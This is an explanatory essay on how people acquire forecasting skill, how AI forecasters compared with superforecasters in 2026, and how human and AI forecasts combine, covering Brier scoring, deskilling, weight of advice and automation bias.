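# Preserving human forecasting and research judgment when AI forecasters outperform people

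## What forecasting skill is and how people acquire it

Forecasting, as psychologists study it, means estimating the probability of an event before anyone knows whether it will happen. Intelligence analysts forecast when they estimate the chance of a coup, and investors, doctors and weather offices make similar estimates. AI systems now forecast world events about as accurately as the best people, so anyone who needs a probability can get one from an AI system. Whether people who do this lose the skill, or never gain it, depends partly on what the skill consists of and how people acquire it. Much of what psychologists know about this comes from a series of forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015.

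### Scoring a forecast

A probabilistic forecast needs an event, a deadline and a numerical probability. One tournament question asked whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by 31 December 2011. Others can later score an answer of "30%", but they can't score "a distinct possibility" because nobody can say what result would count against it.

A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a 30% forecast was good. Researchers therefore average over many questions, usually with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. An event that happens counts as 1, and an event that does not counts as 0. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to everything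 scores 0.25.

The formula gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If an event has probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. For an event with a true chance of 80%, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.20, even though it scores better four times in five. Someone who cares more about finishing first than about a low average may therefore still exaggerate. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, suspect that the best tournament forecasters did this shortly before questions closed, by pushing small probabilities too close to zero.

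A low Brier score reflects two abilities, calibration and resolution. A person is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance do happen. Resolution is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every morning in a city where half the days are wet. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless because they don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

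The Brier score equals calibration error minus resolution, plus a term for how variable the events are. In the rainy city, that last term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for every forecaster. A forecaster who always says 50% has no calibration error and no resolution, and so scores 0.25. A second forecaster says 90% on half the days and 10% on the others, and it rains at those rates. Resolution is then (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16, which lowers the score to 0.09. A third sorts the days equally well but says 100% and 0%, which adds a calibration error of 0.01 and brings the score to 0.10. Any claim about lost skill has to distinguish calibration from resolution, because a person who switches to cautious forecasts can stay well calibrated while losing the ability to tell a wet day from a dry one.

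### The Good Judgment Project

A forecasting tournament gives every entrant the same questions and scoring rule. The results show which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate on which topics, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues explain in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, had five university-based groups compete to predict world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. After two years its lead was large enough that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

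The project matters for the study of skill because its organisers ran experiments inside the competition. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first year, which began with 2,246 people. Some traded in prediction markets. The organisers randomly assigned the other 1,593 to different kinds of training, and to work alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in online teams of up to 25. The training took about 45 minutes. The more effective version taught people to start from a reference class (a set of similar past cases in which the event's frequency gives a first estimate), to average several estimates, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. Everyone could revise a forecast until the question closed. Leaderboards showed Brier scores, but pay did not depend on accuracy.

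Forty-five minutes of probability training was enough to make a lasting difference. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) follows the training experiment through all four years of the tournament, and the module never took more than an hour. Trained volunteers beat untrained ones on the Brier score by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Moore and colleagues studied confidence in the first three years, using 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people. They compared how sure people were of the outcome they thought most likely with how often it occurred.

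| Condition | Average confidence | How often right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training mainly lowered people's confidence, while teamwork mainly made them right more often. Mellers and colleagues found that team members who commented more were more accurate, which fits the idea that members helped each other by sharing news and debating reasons. Seeing the crowd's forecasts without discussion also helped, but less than teamwork did.

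To identify what the trained people had learned, Satopää and colleagues split forecasting error into bias, noise and lack of information. They illustrate the terms with a game in which players give the probability that two coin tosses both come up heads. With no clues, the right answer is 25%, for an expected Brier score of about 0.19. A player who has information, from seeing the first toss, can say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, which lowers the score to 0.125. A player's forecasts are biased if she wrongly believes that the coin favours heads by 60 to 40 and so says 36% every time. Her forecasts are noisy if she mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one. She then also switches between 50% and 0%, but with no connection to the outcome, which raises the score to 0.25.

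Satopää and colleagues estimate that the training, which the organisers had designed to cure biases, helped people working alone almost entirely by reducing noise. Less noise cut their Brier scores by 6.2%, less bias cut them by 0.8%, and better information contributed nothing. The estimate depends on a statistical model, and the noise term could include effects the model fails to capture, although the researchers' checks on simulated data make that less likely. If the estimate is right, a good part of forecasting skill is routine. A person who begins every question from a base rate, and who knows that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 while 90% means 9 to 1, gives steadier answers than one who goes by hunches. Other results point the same way. In Scientific American, researchers who tested a one-hour training reported that trained forecasters later revised their forecasts in smaller, more frequent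 steps. In the fourth year of the tournament, trained volunteers labelled the reasoning behind their forecasts, and those who said they had used comparison cases were more accurate, while using principles from political science showed no such benefit.

After the first year, the project put its top 2%, 60 people whom it called superforecasters, in five teams of their own. Thirty days before questions resolved, superforecasters were far more accurate than trained members of ordinary teams, with an average Brier score of 0.08 against 0.14 on the same 140 questions. Luck cannot explain this, because lucky people would have slipped back towards the average in the second year and the superforecasters did not. But the project did not choose them at random, so the effects of talent, teammates and effort are hard to separate. They also forecast more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question against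 1.6 for members of regular teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of the project's volunteers, links accuracy to cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork. It also reports that the best forecasters regarded forecasting as a skill that takes deliberate practice.

It is less clear whether practice made them better. In the first three years, people who forecast more often on each question were more accurate, but they chose how much to practise, and keen people may differ in other ways. Returning volunteers did not have significantly better Brier scores than newcomers. Moore and colleagues likewise found that people with one, two and three years of experience were about equally well calibrated. Calibration did improve between the start and end of a tournament year, but the questions also changed, so practice may not explain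 the improvement.

There is strong evidence that short instruction improves forecasting, but only weak evidence that repetition alone does. Everyone in these experiments, trained or not, kept making forecasts and seeing their scores for months, and Moore and colleagues think this feedback may have reinforced the training. No group took the lesson and then stopped forecasting, which is roughly what a trained analyst does after handing the work to a machine. The experiments therefore don't show whether the benefit lasts without practice, a gap that matters a great deal for AI. The volunteers were also unusually well educated, since entry required a bachelor's degree and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training.

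### The learning loop

One round of practice in the tournament's first year began on 1 September 2011 with the question of whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year.

1. **Choose a reference class.** The forecaster looks for similar cases, such as earlier four-month periods in the same waters. Deadly clashes had occurred in roughly 20% of them.
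2. **Find evidence.** The forecaster asks what makes this autumn different from the usual one, and in which direction.
3. **Commit to a number.** The project's best forecasters began at about 20% and lowered the figure as the weeks passed quietly.
4. **See the outcome.** On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death.
5. **Compare.** On the 0-to-1 scale the trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, a very bad result. Untrained people working alone scored about 0.66.
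6. **Revise the method.** The forecaster decides whether the reference class was wrong, whether the number fell too fast, or whether nothing needs to change.

If an AI supplies the number at the start, the first three steps disappear, because the user doesn't need to pick a reference class, weigh evidence or commit to a forecast. Comparing the outcome with the forecast then measures the AI's error, and the user has no method of their own to revise. The user can still learn how far to trust the AI on different sorts of question, which is useful, but a person could know a lot about that without being able to forecast. How much of the process disappears depends on how people use the AI. Someone who reads through the AI's evidence and argues with it still does part of the second step, and someone who writes down their own number before looking at the AI's keeps the whole loop.

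Forecasters learn slowly from this loop even without AI. Questions in the first two years of the tournament stayed open for 102 days on average, and Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, note that judging a forecaster often takes months or years. Forecasters may also draw the wrong lesson from a result. In the China Sea case, people with better methods did worse than people with none, but a forecaster who abandoned base rates in response would have learned something false, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Bad reasoning can also score well by luck. *The Inner Game of Forecasting*, a course text, gives the example of a forecaster who is sure that a candidate will win an election by taking Michigan, Virginia and Georgia. The forecaster gets an excellent score even though the candidate loses all three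 states and wins by taking California instead.

Forecasting scores are noisy. If events truly have a 70% chance, a forecaster who always says 70% has an expected advantage of only 0.01 per question over one who always says 60%, and the worse forecaster scores better on the 30% of questions where the event doesn't happen. It takes about 340 independent questions for the expected advantage to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for telling a difference from chance. Participants in the second year of the tournament answered 65 questions on average, so reaching 340 at that pace would take more than five years.

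Other fields are easier to learn in. Psychologists call a learning environment "kind" when the feedback people get is a good guide to the situations where they will use what they learned, and "wicked" when it is not. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019) applies this distinction to engineering. Rain forecasting is kind because forecasters learn the answer the next day and can try again at once. Mellers and colleagues point out that meteorologists, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors all get clear, repeated feedback and are well calibrated. In an earlier long-term study by Philip Tetlock, political experts who mostly lacked such feedback were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average. Moore and colleagues do not credit feedback with the whole difference, because their volunteers were well calibrated from the outset, before feedback could have had much effect.

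### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Two terms from medicine describe what AI might do to this kind of learning. Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of use, and never-skilling means failing to acquire one because the AI did the work during training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, associate deskilling with experienced doctors and never-skilling with trainees, and ask researchers to evaluate them separately. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, use the same two terms and give a colonoscopy study as their example of deskilling. They add "mis-skilling", which means learning a flawed skill and believing it is sound. Both papers are mainly conceptual. Xu and colleagues say that the evidence for skill loss is early and that few studies have followed people over time.

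Deskilling and never-skilling require different tests. To show deskilling among forecasters, a researcher would need to score the same people without AI before and after a period of relying on it. People who never learned the skill have no earlier score to compare with, so the researcher would have to compare beginners who trained with AI to similar beginners who trained without it. Either way, outcomes are so noisy that a real decline could take hundreds of questions to detect. Merkle and colleagues use shorter cognitive tests that predict forecasting accuracy, and *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* takes one hour. These tests are meant to find good forecasters, however, and a test of general reasoning might miss the decay of a habit such as looking up base rates.

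A study can measure aided performance, which is how well a person does while using the AI, or unaided skill, which is how well the same person does without it. An analyst who copies the forecasts of an AI with a Brier score of 0.10 will also score 0.10, whether the analyst's unaided score is a respectable 0.15 or no better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. Aided performance can therefore improve for years while unaided skill declines, and an office that keeps only the final forecasts can't detect the decline from its records. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence shows it is wrong, has to be measured separately, because a skilled forecaster may defer to a wrong answer when time is short and a poor one may reject a right answer out of distrust.

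The same distinctions apply to research judgment, which is the ability to choose questions, predict what a study will find, weigh evidence and notice when a result is wrong. A scientist who writes down the expected result of an experiment before running it goes through the same loop as a tournament forecaster, and a Brier score can grade the prediction. The choice of question is much harder to grade, because the results may take years and the scientist seldom finds out what other questions would have yielded.

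## Where AI forecasters stand and what human judgment still adds

AI systems matched the best human forecasters only in 2026, and the evidence comes mostly from the kinds of questions used in forecasting tournaments. When *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public test of AI forecasting, human experts still beat the best language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). A person who is no more accurate than an AI can still improve a forecast that combines the two. Whether they do depends largely on how often the person and the AI are wrong about the same things.

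### Results in 2026

ForecastBench gives AI systems 500 questions in each round. Software writes half of them, the "dataset questions", from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, the "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the results no longer distinguished several AI systems from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. A test of whether the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, which means it found no significant difference but did not establish that they are equal.

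Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in October the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning just over 61. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and someone who always answers 50% would score 50. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The AI systems have answered different questions since. The institute adjusts for differences in question difficulty but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a financial interest, since it sells superforecasters' predictions, but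 the objection has some merit because teamwork made people more accurate in the 2011 to 2015 tournament experiments. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 and had published no results from it by early December.

The forecasting site Metaculus gives people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. Its Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions a season, so luck plays a large part in the results. People took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup and an AI came third, according to Scott Alexander's July blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup, the first time an AI had won, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who forecasts professionally and works with an AI forecasting company, compares these tournaments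 to exhibition matches. The next Cup ends on 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus's schedule.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, or automated AI forecasters. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead fell to 0.26 in summer 2026, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but people held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so an analyst who picks an AI forecaster without checking its record may get much worse forecasts than the top ten bots' results suggest.

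AI systems also do well on some narrower professional forecasts. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) used a system from the startup Samaya to forecast quarterly company earnings. Its forecasts were more accurate than Wall Street's estimates 40 times out of 50.

### Copying the market

For each market question, ForecastBench supplies the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. That price is already a good forecast, so a system can score well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

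Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, measured how much of the scores copying the market price could explain. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions when they weren't given the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 when they were. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. This comparison is slightly harsh on the entries because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days more recent than the one in the prompts. Even against the older price, three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying it would have.

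This objection is serious for most of the leaderboard but weaker against the claim of parity at the top, because the superforecasters saw the market prices too and could also have benefited from them. One wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. The superforecasters' median forecast beat the market by 0.017 on the Brier score, and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) measures how much a forecast improves a prediction that already includes the market price, which is a more useful test for anyone deciding whether to keep human forecasters. Across 25 rounds, standard language models added about 0.001 on a scale of statistical fit, and newer models added no more than older ones. Superforecasters added about 0.09. This suggests that skilled people noticed things that both the market and the standard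 models missed, but the human figure comes from only 23 people in the 2024 round, and Vaticinus builds forecasting systems of its own. The result also may not hold for the systems that now match superforecasters, because specialised systems that do their own research scored somewhat higher than the standard models.

The Financial Times tested AI forecasting on US interest rate decisions. By Good Judgment's account, an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters did beat the market, in one case by holding their forecast of a September 2025 rate cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. That one success is poor evidence of judgment, because a reckless forecaster who said 100% would also have scored perfectly.

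### Conditional, causal and unusual questions

Forecasting tournaments test predictions of whether something will happen, but people making decisions more often want to know what will happen if they choose one option over another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes how little anyone knows about AI accuracy on these conditional questions.

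A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. In November 2026, the institute's staff thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, but would not guess how it compared with an ordinary intelligent person. When the institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. The staff were preparing a new test.

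Causal questions are even harder. Voters may elect Democrats because the economy is already weak. If so, a Democratic victory would predict a bad economy without causing one. An AI could forecast outcomes under many combinations of background conditions and compare those that differ only in who wins, a task that would take people far too long. Scoring the answer is difficult because nobody observes what would have happened if the other party had won. The institute's researchers are therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game that they can replay from a saved position with a single change. Good performance in the game would be encouraging, but it would not establish how well AI handles real policies.

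AI forecasters also predict AI progress poorly, and people do no better. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI did solve one. Keeping human forecasters as a safeguard against AI errors would have given an organisation little protection on this question, because they made the same mistake as the AI forecasters.

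Superforecasters expect people to keep an advantage where data are scarce. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey in which many said that AI does well on weather, sport and finance but struggles with geopolitical questions that depend on context. They made these comments in early 2026, before the results above, and nobody has yet tested their claims on a large set of sparse-data questions.

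### When a less accurate person improves the forecast

Suppose an office has one forecast from an AI and another from a less accurate analyst. It could ignore the analyst or combine the two forecasts. Let *a* be the typical size of the AI's error and *h* the typical size of the analyst's, where an error is the gap between the forecast and the event's true probability. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if the errors are always in the same direction and proportional, and 0 if they are unrelated.

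If the office gives the analyst a weight *w* and the AI the rest, the average squared error of the mixture is

w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·a·h.

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (a² − r·a·h) / (a² + h² − 2·r·a·h).

The analyst deserves a positive weight whenever r is below a/h. With an AI error of 0.10 and a human error of 0.15, that limit is 0.67. The formula assumes that neither forecaster leans consistently too high or too low. A few cases show how quickly the human contribution can shrink:

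| Case | a | h | r | Best weight on the person | Reduction in the AI's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.31 | 31% |
| Mildly related errors | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 13% |
| More closely related errors | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 4% |
| At the limit | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0 | none |
| Person loses skill | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 1% |
| AI improves | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

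In the second case, the 13% reduction lowers the Brier score by only 0.0013, because most of a Brier score comes from chance that no forecaster can remove. The office also has to weight the two forecasts roughly correctly. If it averages them, the error rises to 0.102, slightly worse than the AI alone. An analyst with useful information can still make the forecasts worse by overruling the AI too often.

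If the analyst in the second case sees the AI's forecast and moves halfway towards it, the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.71. The analyst's own error falls to about 0.10, so the limit on r rises too. An office that knew the analyst had moved halfway could recover the original forecast and keep the full gain. In practice, people move by different amounts on different questions, and few offices record how far. If the office keeps giving the analyst a weight of 0.23, the gain drops from 13% to 10%. If the analyst copies the AI's forecast, the analyst's forecast adds nothing. An analyst who can always see the AI's answer may also stop looking for separate evidence, which would cause the same loss more gradually.

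Experiments with AI models as the weaker partner support the idea that a less accurate forecaster can still add value. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combined forecasts from fairly small language models with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods on 4,974 questions. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but the combination's was 3.35% better. When the models saw the existing forecast before making their own, the value they could add fell by about half. Analysts may not respond to an AI's forecast as these models responded to a market's, but the result shows that just seeing a stronger forecast first can remove much of the value a weaker forecaster could add.

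The same pattern appears when researchers combine AI systems with each other. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, searched for the best mixture of five models on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but leaving it out reduced the mixture's accuracy the most because its forecasts differed more from the rest. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro barely reduced accuracy, since either could replace the other. The earlier *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) reported that two older models became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but that averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better still.

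### How similar the errors are

Whether real people fall below the limit depends on how closely their errors match those of AI. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 Metaculus questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, a range taken from earlier research on different questions.

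The correlation of 0.77 can't be compared with the limit of 0.67 because Spiro measured errors against what happened, which is always 0 or 1. When an event with an 80% chance fails to occur, every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction. On such events, two forecasters with errors of 0.10 and 0.15 would show a correlation of about 0.91 even if their misjudgments were unrelated. The limit also rises, to about 0.96, so the formula gives the same weight as long as all three inputs use the same measure of error.

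In Spiro's figures, Claude had a Brier score of 0.161 and GPT-4o had 0.183 (lower is better). Their errors had a correlation of 0.82, below the 0.94 at which adding GPT-4o would stop helping. The best weighted average of the two would give GPT-4o a weight of about 0.3 and improve on Claude's score by about 4%. A second AI therefore helps a little, but it is a poor substitute for an independent opinion. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084, far better than any of these models. Current systems have since overtaken these models.

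*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) has the best available numbers on how closely human and AI errors correlate. On ForecastBench questions, the errors of GPT-5 and human forecasters had a correlation of 0.96, and combining their forecasts was no more accurate than using the recalibrated human forecasts alone. However, the human forecasts in that analysis had an average squared error of 0.51, about twice that of always answering 50%, so the result is weak evidence about skilled forecasters. When people and GPT-5 predicted the effect sizes in 43 social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22. People were more accurate there, and adding GPT-5's predictions to theirs reduced the error by about 3%. Byun and Wilder also tried to make GPT-5 less similar to people by asking it to argue against the obvious answer or look for what others had missed.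 This often lowered the correlation, but made it negative in only one of twelve tests.

The formula in their mathematical argument is hard to apply because the office must know how good the AI is and how its errors relate to the analyst's. Nobody knows this for a new model or a new kind of question. Guaranteeing that a person will do better with the AI than without it then requires much stronger conditions, and the safest case is one where the person and the AI tend to err in opposite directions.

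Spiro also looked for signs that people had begun to copy AI. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards those of the models, but no further than expected if everyone was learning more about the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the later forecasts came from early 2023, when few forecasters had reason to trust a chatbot. The result is therefore weak evidence about an office in 2026 where the AI is as good as the best analyst.

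### Is the skill worth preserving?

The most direct reason to keep human forecasting skill is that people can catch AI errors. An analyst who works from separate evidence will sometimes notice that an AI has misread a question or relied on a stale source. De Neufville has also seen AI forecasters misapply probability, fail to read some web pages and miss connections that other forecasters would make. Checking one AI with another helps less than it appears to, because AIs share errors. But human checking only helps if the checker is good. In the table above, an analyst whose error has grown to 0.25 contributes almost nothing, and one who confidently overrules the AI would make the forecasts worse.

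Outages are a weaker reason to preserve human forecasting skill. Most questions about world events stay open for weeks or months, so an office can usually wait a day for its AI to come back. Being able to work without AI matters more in jobs where someone needs an answer within minutes, or where a supplier could withdraw a model permanently.

Someone also has to choose the questions, a part of forecasting that Good Judgment says ForecastBench does not test. It seems plausible that people who have made forecasts ask better questions, because they have had to work out what would count as an answer, though no experiment cited here tests this. De Neufville argues that the probability of a single outcome is often of little use to a decision maker, who needs to know why the outcome is likely and what would change its probability, but expects AI to help with explanations and alternatives too.

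Harford argues that much of the value of a good scenario-planning exercise lies in the discussion, because it brings experts and decision makers together to think about the future in an orderly way. That would be true even if the AI were never wrong. Harford compares asking for a finished forecast to having an AI write an essay, where the result may be excellent but the person has skipped the thinking. As some evidence that the process changes people, Harford cites work by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, presumably because good forecasting requires an open mind. Reading an AI's forecasts involves none of that practice, so there is no reason to assume it would have the same effect.

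One argument against relying on human forecasters is that they are slow and expensive. Alexander estimates that a superforecaster team needs several weeks and thousands of dollars per problem, while de Neufville estimates that an AI can do a person's week of research in half an hour. De Neufville now also thinks human judgment matters less than it seemed to, because people often rely on it when a full analysis would take too long, and an AI can do that analysis. If he is right, part of what forecasters call skill is a way of coping with limited time, and they will need it less.

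Keeping people in the process can also reduce accuracy if their forecasts receive more weight than they deserve. This is a reason not to let people overrule the AI, but a weaker reason to stop them from practising. An office can ask its analysts for their own forecasts and score them, but still act on the AI's forecast. This takes analysts' time but doesn't make the forecast the office uses less accurate.

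People have also given up many skills to machines without regretting it. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, for example, and this hasn't made their bridges worse. But an engineer can check a calculator's answer at once, whereas an AI's forecasts could become slightly worse without anyone noticing for hundreds of questions. Organisations therefore have good reason to keep some people who can forecast independently, though not everyone who reads a forecast needs to be able to make one.

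## What people do with an accurate AI forecast

An analyst who sees an AI's forecast can adopt it, ignore it or move part of the way towards it. The choice affects the accuracy of the final forecast and how much of the analyst's own reasoning goes into it. In experiments, people usually give advice too little weight, even when the adviser has a better record than they do. But they also follow wrong advice despite having evidence that should make them doubt it.

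### Weight of advice

Psychologists measure how far a person moves with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose an analyst gives an event a 40% chance, sees that the AI gives it 70%, and settles on 61%. The analyst has moved 21 of the 30 points toward the AI's forecast, so the weight on that forecast is 0.7. An analyst who stays at 40% gives it a weight of 0, and one who copies the AI gives it a weight of 1.

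Nobody can calculate the weight without the first estimate. An office that records only the AI's 70% and the analyst's final 61% can't tell whether the analyst started at 40% and moved most of the way to the AI's number, started at 52% and moved half of the way, or started at 61% and ignored the AI. Asking for the first estimate afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the AI's number may have changed what the analyst remembers thinking.

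The measure is also unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. An analyst who starts at 68%, sees 70% and ends at 74% has a weight of 3, which means very little. Researchers usually drop or cap such cases, and how they do it can change the conclusion. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people play a city manager who forecasts quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. After dropping small gaps and capping extreme values, the researchers found an average weight of 0.38 for advice from the city's AI system and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. When they fitted a single weight to all the answers for each adviser, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first estimate, the figures were 0.65 and 0.55. The same answers can therefore be used to claim that people moved less than halfway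 towards the advice or more than halfway. An average can also hide a mixture of strategies, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out. A mean weight of 0.5 could come from people who all split the difference, or from a group in which half copied the advice and half ignored it.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. The combination formula in the previous section implies that moving halfway is sensible if the adviser is about as accurate as you are, but too little if the adviser is clearly better.

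### Deference and automation bias

A high weight of advice is sensible when the AI has a much better record than the analyst and the analyst has no relevant information that the AI lacked. Automation bias is following the AI's forecast despite evidence against it. For example, an analyst shows automation bias by submitting the AI's 70% chance that a bill will pass this week after reading that parliament has postponed the vote. An analyst who has no such evidence, but stays at 40% only because it was their own estimate, makes the opposite mistake of discounting a better forecaster.

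Many studies classify these cases by whether the AI turned out to be right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies people as over-relying on the AI if they switch from the right answer to the AI's wrong one, and as relying too much on themselves if they start with a wrong answer and reject the AI's right one. If the person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

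In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that counting every wrong AI answer a person follows as over-reliance confuses bad decisions with bad luck. Suppose an analyst and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. If the analyst can't tell which 70, the best policy is to follow the AI every time, yet the usual scheme would count the other 30 answers as over-reliance. If the analyst instead followed the AI on only 70 questions chosen at random, the expected number of right answers would fall from 70 to 58.

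Guo and colleagues compare the analyst with a rational person who has the same information. An analyst over-relies on the AI by following it more often than that person would, and under-relies by following it less often. The researchers distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it on the wrong questions. An office would need to address the two losses differently, because telling analysts how accurate the AI is might correct how often they follow it but wouldn't help them recognise which of its forecasts are bad.

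This approach suits forecasting better than the usual one, because a single outcome can't show that a 70% forecast was wrong. It requires a record of what the person would have forecast without the AI, and enough questions to estimate how accurate the person and the AI are in different situations, but few studies have both.

### Ignoring good advice

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans 160 photographs each and asked how likely it was that the person pictured was over 21. After each answer, participants saw an AI's verdict, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 50%. By that measure, participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time. The advice therefore improved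 their accuracy by less than a third as much as copying the AI would have. Even after seeing the advice, 91% of participants were less accurate than the AI.

In a study where people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, participants barely changed their estimates when the AI agreed with a confident first answer. They changed them most when it contradicted a confident answer, but seldom enough to switch answers. Those who were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 went from 98% to 78% sure, on average, after the AI disagreed. Telling half the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time and better than most people made no meaningful difference to how much they changed their estimates. Professional forecasters may respond differently, because guessing ages from photographs takes seconds and involves no research.

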